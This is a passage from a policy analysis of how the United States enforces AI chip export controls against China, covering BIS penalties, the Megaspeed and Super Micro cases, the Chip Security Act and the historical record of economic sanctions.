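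BIS tightened policy again in November with a rule on overseas data centres that treats remote access to powerful AI chips as an export, and providers have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence or cut off their Chinese customers, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). SemiAnalysis has since tracked $12.58 billion of cloud business that customers or providers delayed or cancelled. Gibson Dunn had doubted in January that existing law let BIS regulate such services, so the rule may face a legal challenge. The House had passed a bill to settle the question, but Nanos and colleagues still described it as forthcoming in early December.

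As of December 2026, BIS considers H200 sales to China case by case, refuses sales of more powerful chips by default and requires licences for large rentals abroad. The *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) from C4ADS, a Washington research organisation, lists the remaining gaps, including resale through third countries and the lack of a permanent legal framework for the controls.

None of these changes was a response to inspectors catching China breaking an agreement, so they are imperfect evidence of how Washington would treat a violator. A formal finding of a violation might make a refusal to supply chips harder to reverse. But Chinese officials have seen American restrictions change several times in two years as trade talks and domestic politics shifted, and they could reasonably expect to outlast another one.

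### Does denial build up the target's own industry?

Critics of export controls argue that refusing to sell chips creates a protected market for the target country's own manufacturers. According to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*, Nvidia's Jensen Huang has called Chinese developers' move to Huawei chips a "horrible outcome" for America. Huang has an obvious interest in selling to China, but the shift is real. SemiAnalysis put Huawei's output at 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025, and Epoch AI expects 1.5 million in 2026. Epoch AI also reported that Huawei overtook Nvidia as China's leading source of AI computing power after the H20 restrictions. Nvidia had 66 per cent of the Chinese market in 2024, and analysts at Bernstein think its share could fall to about 8 per cent.

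Refusing to supply chips could also help Huawei improve. Much of Nvidia's advantage lies in its software. Leading AI companies have used that software for demanding work and exposed faults, which Nvidia then fixed. Chinese developers who cannot get Nvidia chips may do the same for Huawei. DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers, plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips at a new site, according to TechNode (2026).

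However, DeepSeek currently plans to use those chips only to answer users' requests, not to train models. It tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but could not complete a run, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia chips. Epoch AI expects that, for at least the next few years, Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them.

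Huawei's growth has also relied on foreign parts. A teardown of its leading 2025 chip, the Ascend 910C, found processors from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Of the 1.5 million chips Epoch expects in 2026, about 240,000 use Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Half use a slower kind of memory, and most of the rest use stockpiled or smuggled memory. Epoch expects the stockpile to run out during the year. With Chinese memory alone, Huawei's output could be about 1 per cent of Nvidia's in 2028. If Huawei smuggled ten times as much memory as China supplied, its output would still be only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

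On Epoch's figures, a thirteenfold increase would bring Huawei's output to half of what Nvidia is producing in 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank that favours the controls, overstates the gap when it says that even a hundredfold increase by 2027 would leave Huawei below half of Nvidia's output. The council is more persuasive when it says that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029.

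Continued American sales also seem unlikely to have kept China dependent. Beijing was subsidising its chip industry long before 2022, and it restricted purchases of the H20 after Washington allowed them again. Refusing to sell China chips has probably increased demand for Huawei's, while the controls on chipmaking machines and memory have limited how many Huawei can make. A government that withheld finished chips but kept selling the machines would give its target's chipmakers both a captive market and the means to supply it.

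The objection grows stronger over time. In Epoch's optimistic scenario for 2030, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year, up to twenty times its 2026 output. That would still be less than a fifth of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028, but it would be enough to train very large models without foreign help. Each year of being denied chips also gives Chinese firms more practice at managing without American suppliers, so the same threat would probably deter Beijing less in 2030 than it does now.

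For now, the bigger weakness of this penalty is that China buys so few chips from American suppliers. An agreement would have to offer China more chips before anyone could threaten to withhold them. Selling three million at once would give China most of the benefit in advance. Smaller yearly quotas would leave China with more to lose, if it wanted the chips and believed that the next quota depended on its compliance.

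## Penalties on companies that break chip export rules

Fines and prosecutions can be limited to the companies that broke the rules, whereas supply denial affects every chip buyer in a country, including those that did nothing wrong. The United States has fined and prosecuted technology exporters, but its largest recent fines were against American sellers, and the Chinese buyers generally kept what they had bought.

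### Fines, prison and blacklists

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, BIS can fine a company up to twice the value of an illegal transaction or a few hundred thousand dollars, whichever is more. It does not have to prove that the company meant to break the law. The Justice Department can prosecute deliberate violations, which carry up to 20 years in prison.

BIS can also restrict a company's trade. Once it puts a foreign company on the Entity List, exporters need a licence to supply that company, and BIS usually refuses to grant one. BIS can also send an "is informed" letter, which notifies one supplier that it needs a licence to ship to a particular customer. A denial order is harsher, because it bars a company from exporting goods covered by American rules and bars everyone else from supplying it with them. BIS often suspends a denial order as part of a settlement, so that it can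 activate the order if the company breaks the rules again.

A foreign data-centre operator that altered governed chips in breach of a licence could face any of these penalties. But if it had no assets or staff within reach of American courts, only the trade restrictions would hurt it much.

### What three companies paid

| Company and date of penalty | Illegal sales | Penalty | Penalty as a multiple of sales | Time from first violation | Time from last violation |
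|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seagate, April 2023 | $1.1 billion | $300 million | 0.27 | 2 years 8 months | 1 year 7 months |
| Cadence, July 2025 | $45 million | About $140 million | 3.1 | Nearly 10 years | About 4½ years |
| Applied Materials, February 2026 | $126 million | $252 million | 2.0 | 4 to 5 years | 3 to 4 years |

Seagate sold hard drives to the Chinese company Huawei without the licence that an American rule had required since August 2020. Its two main competitors had stopped selling to Huawei, which left Seagate as the only supplier. Seagate's fine was less than a seventh of the maximum the law allowed, which was about $2.2 billion. BIS also let it pay in instalments over five years and suspended a denial order against it.

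Cadence makes chip design software. It sold its products to China's National University of Defense Technology, a military university on the Entity List, using an alias for the university. According to the Department of Justice's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million*, Cadence's head of sales in China told colleagues to use the alias in English and to write the university's real name only in Chinese characters. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Cadence Design Systems to Pay $95 Million Penalty to BIS* (2025) dates the first of these violations to September 2015. The criminal and civil penalties totalled about $213 million before each agency credited Cadence for part of what it paid the other.

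Applied Materials shipped ion implanters, machines used in making chips, to its Korean subsidiary for assembly and then on to a Chinese company on the Entity List. Its $252 million fine was the largest the law allowed, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Applied Materials to Pay $252 Million Penalty to BIS* (2026). The company must also audit its export compliance several times.

The two later penalties were much larger relative to the sales, so a company deciding today whether to break the rules should expect a harsher penalty than Seagate's, though it can still expect the penalty to take years to arrive. BIS normally has five years to bring a civil case, which is longer than many AI chips remain useful at the frontier. Cadence earned some leniency by agreeing to extend that time limit.

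In November 2026 the Department of Justice (2026) and the Commerce Department claimed an "eighteen-fold increase" in export-control fines over the Biden administration, without explaining how they calculated it. If they meant total fines, the current administration would have to have imposed at least $5.4 billion, because Seagate alone was fined $300 million under Biden. BIS's fines on Cadence and Applied Materials add up to $347 million.

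### When a fine deters

A company tempted to make an illegal sale can compare its profit with the fine it expects to pay. Call the value of the sale S and the profit margin m, so the profit is mS. If BIS fines the company twice the value of the sale, it loses 2S. The chance of paying is pq, the probability that investigators detect the sale multiplied by the probability that a penalty follows. The fine deters only if

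**pq × 2S > mS, or pq > m/2.**

At a 50 per cent margin, the chance of paying the penalty must therefore exceed 25 per cent to deter a violation. This follows from the earlier deterrence formula, with a gain of mS that the violator keeps in full (r = 1) and a further loss of 2S. The next table applies the same reasoning to the three penalties.

| Profit margin on the sale | Chance of paying needed at 0.27 times sales (Seagate) | At 2 times sales (Applied Materials) | At 3.1 times sales (Cadence) |
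|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 37% | 5% | 3% |
| 25% | 92% | 12.5% | 8% |
| 50% | Impossible | 25% | 16% |
| 75% | Impossible | 37.5% | 24% |

BIS estimated that Seagate's fine was more than twice its net profit from the sales, which implies a profit margin below 14 per cent. Even so, Seagate might have made the sales if it had thought its chance of paying the fine was just below one in two.

The law bases the maximum fine on the price, not the profit, so it deters low-margin companies much more than high-margin ones. The server maker Super Micro had a gross margin of about 11 per cent in its 2025 financial year, so a maximum fine would deter it if the chance of having to pay were above roughly 6 per cent. Nvidia's gross margin has recently been above 70 per cent, so the chance would have to be more than 35 per cent.

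Epoch AI assumed that investigators detect about a quarter of chip smuggling. If that held for every kind of violation, a company with a 50 per cent margin would just break even if BIS imposed the maximum fine for every violation it detected. A large manufacturer is probably easier to catch than a small reseller, since investigators can demand its sales records and question its staff. Regular inspections of governed chips would raise the detection rate further.

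Delay weakens the deterrent. Suppose a company pays the fine five years after the sale and could earn 10 per cent a year on the money in the meantime. A fine of twice the sale is then equivalent to paying 1.24 times the sale on the day of the sale. At a 50 per cent margin, the chance of punishment at which the expected fine equals the profit rises from 25 to about 40 per cent.

### Prison and lost export rights

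A company can treat a fine as a business expense, but managers sentenced to prison have to serve the time themselves. The difference matters because the people who decide on a sale may gain from it personally. Cadence's Chinese sales staff earned commissions for meeting their quotas, according to the Department of Justice. The compliance staff and senior executives responsible for the shipments at Applied Materials no longer work there, which is a far milder outcome than prison.

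Prison is also a better threat than a fine against a small reseller, which may exist only on paper and have no money left to pay. The Department of Justice counted 17 people charged in six investigations into smuggled semiconductors under the current Trump administration. A charge does not guarantee a prison sentence, and American prosecutors can do little about a suspect who stays in China, which has no extradition treaty with the United States.

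A denial order, which takes away a company's export rights, can cost it far more than any fine. Suppose a company makes $100 million in illegal sales at a 50 per cent margin, and its annual profit is $1 billion. The maximum fine is $200 million. If a denial order also cost the company a year's profit, it would lose $1.2 billion in total. The chance of punishment needed to make the illegal sales unprofitable on average would then fall from 25 per cent to about 4 per cent.

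BIS can credibly threaten a small distributor with a denial order. A denial order against Nvidia would cut off customers around the world from the leading AI chips and hurt American investors, so Nvidia has little reason to believe BIS would impose one. BIS can at least activate Seagate's suspended denial order if Seagate commits a second offence.

### ZTE's three months

The case of ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company, shows how powerful a denial order can be. In March 2017 ZTE admitted illegally sending American technology to Iran and agreed to penalties of $1.19 billion, part of which were suspended. BIS also imposed a seven-year denial order but suspended it. ZTE had promised to discipline the employees involved, but BIS discovered that the company had paid most of them their full bonuses and lied about it, so it activated the order on 15 April 2018.

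ZTE relied on American chips and software, and within four weeks of the ban it announced that it had stopped its main operations. Presidents Trump and Xi spoke by telephone on 8 May. Five days later Trump tweeted that they were working to get ZTE back into business, adding "Too many jobs in China lost." In June the Commerce Department agreed to replace the ban with a $1 billion fine, another $400 million held in escrow, a new board and American-appointed compliance monitors. It lifted the ban on 13 July.

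The Senate voted to restore the ban through that year's defence bill, but negotiators dropped the provision from the final version.

ZTE was still punished heavily. BIS made it replace its whole board, which few governments have done to a foreign company, and probably could not have done so without first showing that it could shut ZTE down. But the full penalty lasted only three months, and Trump linked the decision to lift it with trade talks. A Chinese company caught tampering with governed chips might reasonably expect China's president to raise the case with the White House.

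### TSMC and Super Micro

TSMC presents a different difficulty because the United States depends on it. In 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart one of Huawei's Ascend AI processors and found a TSMC-made die, the piece of silicon that does the computing. TSMC had produced the die for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, and stopped supplying Sophgo after learning that the die in Huawei's processor matched Sophgo's. American rules had barred TSMC from making such chips for Huawei since 2020.

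Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more. The Bureau of Industry and Security had imposed no such fine by February 2026, when it described the $252 million paid by Applied Materials as its second-highest penalty ever. Leaving aside ZTE's, Seagate's penalty was the highest, so a larger fine on TSMC would have moved Applied Materials to third place.

TSMC may have an adequate defence, since Sophgo could have deceived it about who would use the dies. The US government also had a strong reason to be lenient, because American chip designers rely on TSMC's factories and the company had promised large investments in Arizona. Even a $1 billion penalty would have equalled only about ten days of TSMC's 2024 profit.

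In March 2026 federal prosecutors indicted a co-founder of Super Micro, but not the company itself, over an alleged scheme to send servers containing restricted chips to China. The case concerns sales of about $2.5 billion. Prosecutors alleged that the participants used dummy servers to fool auditors, a trick that would also defeat a careless inspection of governed chips.

Charging an individual rather than the company makes sense if that person hid the scheme from the company, and it also protects employees and shareholders who had no part in it. But the company can keep the revenue unless BIS brings a civil case, which does not require proof of intent. If all $2.5 billion of sales were illegal, the maximum civil fine would be $5 billion, nearly five times Super Micro's fiscal 2025 profit. A fine that large might ruin the company, so officials would probably settle for much less.

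### The Megaspeed inquiry

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that bought Nvidia chips, has become the main test of how the United States handles suspected diversion. According to the Department of Justice, Commerce officials began investigating in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. In May 2025 they asked Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed. The next month, BIS agents and Singaporean officials inspected the company on site and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

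Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025 as well. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that the decision followed inspections of Megaspeed's data centres, and that Megaspeed had seemed reluctant to let Nvidia examine certain boxes (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). A supplier does not need proof to drop an evasive customer, but a government has to show what was in the boxes before it can fine one.

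The government responded more slowly. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that, according to an Nvidia spokesperson, Megaspeed was not on the Entity List or the subject of an "is informed" letter when Nvidia blocked it. Nvidia therefore remained free to supply Megaspeed for at least five months after the investigation began, and possibly for well over a year. The delay may have been justified, because a public blacklisting can prompt suspects to destroy evidence. But Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has blamed Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick for not blacklisting Megaspeed sooner.

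No charges or court filings were public on 1 December 2026, more than 17 months after the inspection, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026). The tracker also repeats a New York Times report, based on unnamed officials, that Nvidia's general counsel contacted the investigators in August 2025 and cited permission from Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS. The Commerce Department says it acted "strictly by the book".

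Singapore's police have so far found no offence but are still investigating, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). The United States therefore has to build its case partly on evidence in a country that has not itself found a crime. It would face the same problem if someone altered governed chips in a Singaporean data centre without breaking Singaporean law.

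### What Nvidia knew

A company that lawfully sells chips to a buyer in Singapore does not automatically break American law if the buyer later sends them to China. Prosecutors generally need to show that the seller knew of the diversion or deliberately ignored the signs. Huang made this defence in a prepared statement for House investigators on 1 December, saying that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them and that, to the best of Huang's knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted any.

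By the end of that 11-hour interview, Huang had accepted that some Nvidia chips had reached China, according to a Democratic congressman's statement quoted by Gioino. The Republican majority said Huang could not recall or did not know what checks Nvidia had made on Megaspeed or why it had stopped selling to it. Two days later, Huang gave the Senate committee the explanation about the boxes and said of smuggling in general, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it".

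If a penalty depends on what a company knew, the company can benefit from not looking too closely. With better location checks, a seller that received an alert about a missing chip could hardly claim ignorance afterwards.

On 30 November, the day before the House interview, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (smaller cloud providers that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool, which had been optional. The tool lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. It covers more than 100,000 data-centre processors, about 0.5 per cent of the 20.2 million advanced AI chips in Epoch AI's worldwide count. Nvidia also said it would keep checking customers' sites after delivery, and created the post of chief compliance officer, who will report to Huang and the board.

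The requirement is useful because it applies to the same kind of business as Megaspeed. Nvidia could refuse further sales to a provider that switched the tool off, much as it did with Megaspeed. But Nvidia would lose revenue each time it enforced the rule, and it announced the programme under heavy political pressure. If that pressure eased, Nvidia might be more lenient with a profitable customer.

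Congress has also begun to ask why officials did so little. After the House interview, Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, ordered the Commerce Department to preserve its records on Nvidia, Megaspeed and Super Micro, and asked for a list of every "is informed" letter since January 2025. The committee authorised a subpoena for Lutnick if he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December, according to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026).

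Huang told the same committee that President Trump had called twice during Huang's brief absence as chief executive, and that Vice-President JD Vance had offered to let officials reassure Nvidia's board about Huang's return. An official deciding whether to penalise Nvidia would know that the president supported its chief executive, though this does not prove that anyone interfered with an investigation.

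### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would make companies check where exported AI chips are. Its sponsor in the House, Bill Huizenga, filed the text as a proposed amendment to the annual defence bill in June 2026. Huizenga (2026), in *AMENDMENT TO RULES COMM. PRINT 119–33*, sets out roughly this sequence:

1. The Commerce Department studies possible security mechanisms and reports to Congress within 210 days of the Act becoming law.
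2. Within a year, it requires exported data-centre AI chips to have a mechanism that can show whether someone has illegally diverted them. This could be a location signal, an on-site audit or a statement from a trusted company that it can account for every chip.
3. If the mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be, the company responsible gets a reasonable time to check or repair it.
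4. If the final regulations include a reporting duty, the company must then tell BIS. The duty would also cover evidence that someone had disabled, faked or otherwise tampered with the mechanism.
5. BIS can verify the chip's owner and location and decide whether to seek a penalty.

A violation of the Act or its regulations would count as a violation of the Export Control Reform Act and carry that law's existing fines and prison terms. The June text does not expressly make tampering an offence in itself or direct Commerce to require a kill switch. A company that failed to report a tampered chip might be fined while the foreign operator who altered it went unpunished, unless the operator had also broken a licence condition or another export rule.

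Successive drafts have weakened the reporting duty. The original *Chip Security Act* (Rep. Huizenga's office, 2025) required licence holders to promptly report any credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, in the wrong hands or altered. Commerce had to impose this duty within 180 days. The committee version of March 2026, as quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), extended the deadline to a year but still stated that the final rule "includes" a reporting requirement. Under the June amendment, the rule only "may include" one, so Commerce could implement that version without requiring anyone to report tampering.

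The June version also lets Commerce waive the Act's requirements if it decides that they unduly burden American competitiveness and conflict with national security, and that its other powers cannot deal with competition from unregulated foreign chips. Commerce must give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed justification.

Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, points out that the bill calls the audits "periodic", which does not guarantee that they will be random or at short notice. An operator who knew the date could move chips back for the day or put dummies in their place, as prosecutors alleged in the Super Micro case.

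The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimated that the committee version would expose "very few additional people and entities" to penalties, and that BIS would need the equivalent of ten more full-time employees, at a total cost of $12 million through 2031. Penalties might be rare because companies would comply, but the new staff would also have to write the regulations, process licences and report to Congress, which would leave little time to pursue violators.

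The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to none, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Congressman Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia privately admitted that chip tracking is feasible but never put this in writing, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

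The Act is not yet law. In November it was one of three chip bills that negotiators were considering for the defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. On 3 December Scott backed the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The next day, Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reported that his was the last approval needed to attach three export-control bills. The final text was then expected within days. If the Chip Security Act is among them, the word "includes" in its final text would require companies to report tampering, while "may include" would let Commerce make reporting voluntary.

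## Whether economic sanctions change what large economies do

Fining a company achieves little if its own government ordered the tampering. Other governments could respond with economic sanctions, which go far beyond chips and restrict a country's trade, finance or travel. Estimates of how often sanctions work range from about 4 to 56 per cent, depending mainly on what researchers count as success. Few of the cases studied involved a target nearly as large as China.

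### How often sanctions succeed

The most influential count of how often sanctions succeed comes from Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues (2007), in *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*. They studied 174 cases that began between 1914 and 2000 and divided some of them by target, goal or phase, which gave 204 episodes. They gave each episode two marks from 1 to 4, one for how far the sender (the country imposing the sanctions) got what it wanted and one for how much the sanctions contributed. They multiplied the two marks and called a score of 9 or more a success. If the sender fully achieved its goal but sanctions contributed little, the episode scores 4 × 2 = 8 and counts as a failure.

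By this standard, 70 of the 204 episodes (34 per cent) succeeded. Hufbauer's *Sanctions Sometimes Succeed* later extended the count to 224 episodes and again found that about a third had succeeded.

In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, Pape (1997) reviewed the 40 successes listed among 115 cases in an earlier edition of the same data and accepted only five. Pape judged that force had settled 18 of the other 35, that there was no evidence the target had made the concession in eight, that six were not economic sanctions, and that three were unclear. Kimberly Ann Elliott, who co-wrote the book, responded in the same journal, which also published a rejoinder, *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*.

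Much of the disagreement about whether sanctions work comes from researchers asking different questions. Hufbauer and colleagues ask whether sanctions helped, so they can count the Allies' economic measures against Germany in both world wars as successes. Pape asks whether sanctions can win a political concession without force. His question is closer to the problem a chip agreement would face, because nobody could safely fall back on force against a nuclear power.

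Two later datasets are much larger. *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) describes one of them, TIES, which has 1,412 cases, including 567 in which a government threatened sanctions but never imposed them. Nearly half of all the cases are trade disputes, which Pape leaves out because they provide little evidence about whether sanctions can achieve political goals.

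The Global Sanctions Data Base covers 1950 to 2023. Yalcin, Felbermayr and colleagues (2025) introduced its fourth release in *The Global Sanctions Data Base*. That release has 1,547 cases of sanctions but no threats of sanctions. Its success ratings come from public documents and officials' announcements. This probably makes sanctions look more successful than they were, since a government that wants to lift them has a reason to say they worked. In *Economic Sanctions*, Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues (2024) advise caution about such declarations.

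| Source | Cases | What counts as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hufbauer and colleagues | 204 episodes, 1914–2000 | The sender at least partly achieves its goal, and sanctions contribute substantially | 34% |
| Pape | 115 cases, 1914–90 | The target makes a political concession that force does not explain | 4% |
| Morgan and colleagues, strict definition | 1,412 cases, 1945–2005 | The target gives in, wholly or partly | 27% of all cases; 37.5% of those with a known outcome |
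| Morgan and colleagues, loose definition | The same | The target gives in or negotiates a settlement | 41% of all cases; 56% of those with a known outcome |
| Felbermayr and colleagues | 455 cases about human rights, 1950–2023 | Officials describe the result as a total or partial success | About 40%, with another 40% still in force |

CNAS's *When Do Economic Sanctions Work Best?* (2019) reports an academic consensus that sanctions produce some meaningful change in behaviour about 40 per cent of the time. The table suggests that researchers agree less than the word "consensus" implies.

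### Threats that made sanctions unnecessary

Records of sanctions have the same gap as the list of nuclear violators, because a government that expects sanctions to hurt may give in before anyone imposes them. A dataset of imposed sanctions therefore tends to understate sanctions' influence, a problem researchers call a selection effect.

In TIES, 576 cases succeeded on the loose definition, 262 of them at the threat stage. If every unknown outcome counts as a failure, the success rate was 46 per cent for cases that never went beyond a threat and 37 per cent for the 845 in which sanctions followed. Hufbauer and colleagues include only 11 episodes that ended with a threat, but nine succeeded, including the American and Canadian threat that helped to stop South Korea from pursuing nuclear weapons in the 1970s. They call such cases "easy victories" because the targets were probably inclined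 to give way already.

Felbermayr and colleagues suspect that the problem has changed over time. Before the 1970s, large countries were no more likely to impose sanctions on much smaller countries than on countries of similar size. One explanation is that small countries usually gave in when threatened. As world trade grew, small countries could more easily do business elsewhere, so threats worked less well and large countries had to impose more of the sanctions they threatened.

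### What successful cases have in common

Countries that impose sanctions succeed more often when they demand less. In the 2007 book, sanctions succeeded in half of the cases that sought a modest concession, such as freeing a prisoner or settling a dispute over seized property. They succeeded in only about 30 per cent of attempts to change a government or limit a country's military strength, and in 21 per cent of attempts to stop a minor military adventure.

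Sanctions also succeeded more often between friendly countries (46 per cent of episodes) than between adversaries (19 per cent). Seven of the nine successes against adversaries involved force or the threat of it. Democracies gave in more often than autocracies.

A target's dependence on trade with the sender only weakly predicted whether sanctions succeeded. The sender accounted for an average of 33 per cent of the target's trade in successful episodes and 29 per cent in failures, and the difference was seldom statistically significant. The cost of the sanctions to the target was a better predictor. Excluding Iraq, that cost averaged twice as large a share of the target's economy in successes as in failures.

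The evidence on whether allies make sanctions more effective is mixed. In TIES, on the strict definition, 51 per cent of multilateral sanctions succeeded, compared with 31 per cent of those imposed by one country. But governments can recruit allies more easily for demands that most countries already accept, and those demands may succeed because they are widely accepted. Hufbauer warns that a large coalition can also weaken sanctions, since its members have to agree on what to give up. The United States has nonetheless needed partners more as other countries have become able to supply the same goods. By Hufbauer's figures, American sanctions without partners succeeded in 10 of 19 episodes before 1970 and 11 of 54 since.

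### How large targets fare

The sender's economy was more than ten times the size of the target's in 80 per cent of the 204 episodes, and more than a hundred times the size in half of them. The American economy is only about one and a half times the size of China's.

Sanctions against targets closer to the sender's size also succeeded about a third of the time, so size alone does not protect a country. In 1956 the United States got Britain to withdraw from the Suez Canal by threatening to deny it credit during a currency crisis. Canada withheld uranium from the European Community and Japan in 1977 until they accepted stricter nuclear safeguards. China made France stop selling arms to Taiwan in the 1990s. In each case the sender controlled something the target badly wanted, and the two were allies or at least on good terms. American chips might give Washington similar leverage over Beijing,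 but the two countries are not on good terms.

The record against large adversaries is much worse. The book's tables list 11 cases against the Soviet Union or China since 1945, and none scored as a success. American pressure on the Soviet Union over Jewish emigration and the Western response to the attempted Soviet coup of August 1991 came close, each scoring 8. The senders got what they wanted both times, but mostly for reasons other than the sanctions. An older case did succeed, though the demand was small. In 1933 Britain banned most imports from the Soviet Union until Moscow released British engineers convicted of spying.

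Eleven failures in 11 cases are good evidence that sanctions on these two countries seldom work, but not that they never do. If such sanctions worked a third of the time, and the cases were independent, the chance of 11 failures in a row would be (2/3)<sup>11</sup>, or about 1 per cent. If they worked a tenth of the time, it would be 0.9<sup>11</sup>, or about 31 per cent. The record also does not show whether size, hostility or autocracy explains the failures, because both countries combined all three.

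It is harder to inflict a serious loss on a large economy. Hufbauer and colleagues estimated that the League of Nations' sanctions on Italy in 1935–36 cost Italy about 30 per cent of the value of the trade they stopped, because Italians could draw on stocks, find substitutes and pay in gold. The United States imported about $439 billion of Chinese goods in 2024. If it had stopped buying all of them and China had lost the same proportion as Italy, the loss would have been about $130 billion, or 0.7 per cent of China's economic output. Financial sanctions and a broad coalition could cost China several times as much, but they would also cost the coalition more.

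### Grain and gas: the Soviet Union, 1980–82

In January 1980, after Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan, President Carter cancelled the sale of 17 million tonnes of American grain. The Soviet Union bought much of what it needed from other countries, above all Argentina, which refused to join the embargo. American farmers were furious. Ronald Reagan promised during his election campaign to end the embargo, and did so in April 1981. Soviet troops stayed in Afghanistan until 1989.

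Reagan imposed sanctions of his own that December, after Poland's communist government declared martial law with Soviet encouragement. He banned American companies from supplying equipment for a pipeline that would carry Siberian gas to western Europe. The following June he extended the ban to their foreign subsidiaries and to European firms using American designs. Britain, France, Italy and West Germany wanted the gas and the contracts, and told their companies to carry on. Reagan lifted the ban in November 1982, and the pipeline was delivering gas within about two years.

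Hufbauer and colleagues gave the pipeline sanctions the lowest possible score. They gave a 9 to the American sanctions on Poland itself, which lasted until 1987. The same event prompted both sets of sanctions, but Poland was small, poor and deep in debt to the West.

These failures also made the threat harder to repeat. In 1985 Congress limited embargoes that covered only farm goods to 60 days unless it voted to extend them, and restricted the president's power to break existing export contracts. Chipmakers and cloud companies would presumably ask for similar protection after a costly dispute over tampering.

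### China after 1989

After the Chinese army killed protesters around Tiananmen Square in June 1989, the United States suspended arms sales and high-level official contacts, and Western governments held up World Bank loans. President George H. W. Bush wanted to preserve the relationship, so within a month he secretly sent his national security adviser to Beijing, and he kept US tariffs on Chinese goods low. Hufbauer describes the sanctions as mild and says that informed officials hardly expected them to change Chinese policy.

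China lifted martial law in Beijing, released some prisoners and allowed the dissident Fang Lizhi to go abroad, but it did not loosen the Communist Party's hold on power. Hufbauer and colleagues scored the episode a 2, but added that the sanctions may still have achieved their real purpose of showing disapproval.

In May 1993, President Clinton announced that the United States would keep its tariffs on Chinese goods low the next year only if China made progress on human rights. Beijing knew the conditions and the deadline. It also knew that American exporters opposed the policy. In May 1994, Clinton acknowledged that China had not made enough progress, but he renewed the low tariffs anyway and dropped the link to human rights.

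### Russia since 2022

From December 2021, American and European leaders repeatedly warned Russia of severe sanctions if it invaded Ukraine. Russia invaded on 24 February 2022, and the sanctions came within days. They included a freeze on about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves. Felbermayr and colleagues recall that scholars almost universally expected the sanctions to cause serious economic harm but not a withdrawal. Russia kept fighting, and that September it announced the annexation of four Ukrainian regions.

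Sanctions harmed Russia's economy less than many had hoped. It shrank by a little over 1 per cent in 2022, grew by about 4 per cent in each of the next two years and grew by about 1 per cent in 2025. Much of that growth came from war production, which does little for living standards.

Yalcin and colleagues compared trade between many pairs of countries up to 2023, allowing for their size and usual trading patterns. They estimate that the sanctions of 2022–23 cut Russia's trade with the countries imposing them by about 24 per cent, relative to its trade with countries that did not. American and Canadian sanctions had the largest effect, and British and Japanese sanctions had the smallest. Trading with China, India and Turkey became easier for Russia, by more than ordinary trade diversion would explain. Yalcin and colleagues think this may have outweighed Russia's losses, though they urge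 caution about the estimates.

The shift is clearest in oil. China and India's combined share of Russia's crude exports rose from 26 per cent in 2021 to close to 75 per cent in early 2023. Russia's total trade with China rose from about $147 billion in 2021 to $245 billion in 2024, then slipped to about $228 billion in 2025.

Russia also kept getting controlled chips, largely through China and Hong Kong. By 2023 its imports of electronics and other goods most useful for weapons were worth only about a tenth less than before the war. But between 2021 and 2024 Chinese exporters raised their prices for controlled goods by almost 90 per cent for Russian buyers, compared with about 9 per cent for others. The same money therefore bought fewer parts, and Russian factories could not always get the ones they wanted.

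### Conduct, capability and example

These cases look like failures because the target did not do what the sender demanded. But governments also use sanctions to limit what a target can do and to warn other countries against following its example. Pape treats an attempt to weaken an opponent's armed forces as economic warfare and an attempt to deny it particular military goods as a strategic embargo, neither of which requires the target to agree to anything.

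| Sanctions | Did the target change its conduct? | Did they limit its capability? |
|---|---|---|
| Grain embargo, 1980–81 | No | Hardly: it found other sellers |
| Pipeline sanctions, 1981–82 | No | Hardly: it completed the pipeline |
| China, from 1989 | A few small concessions | Partly: it lost access to Western arms and bought Russian ones |
| Russia, from 2022 | No | Partly: parts for weapons became dearer and scarcer |

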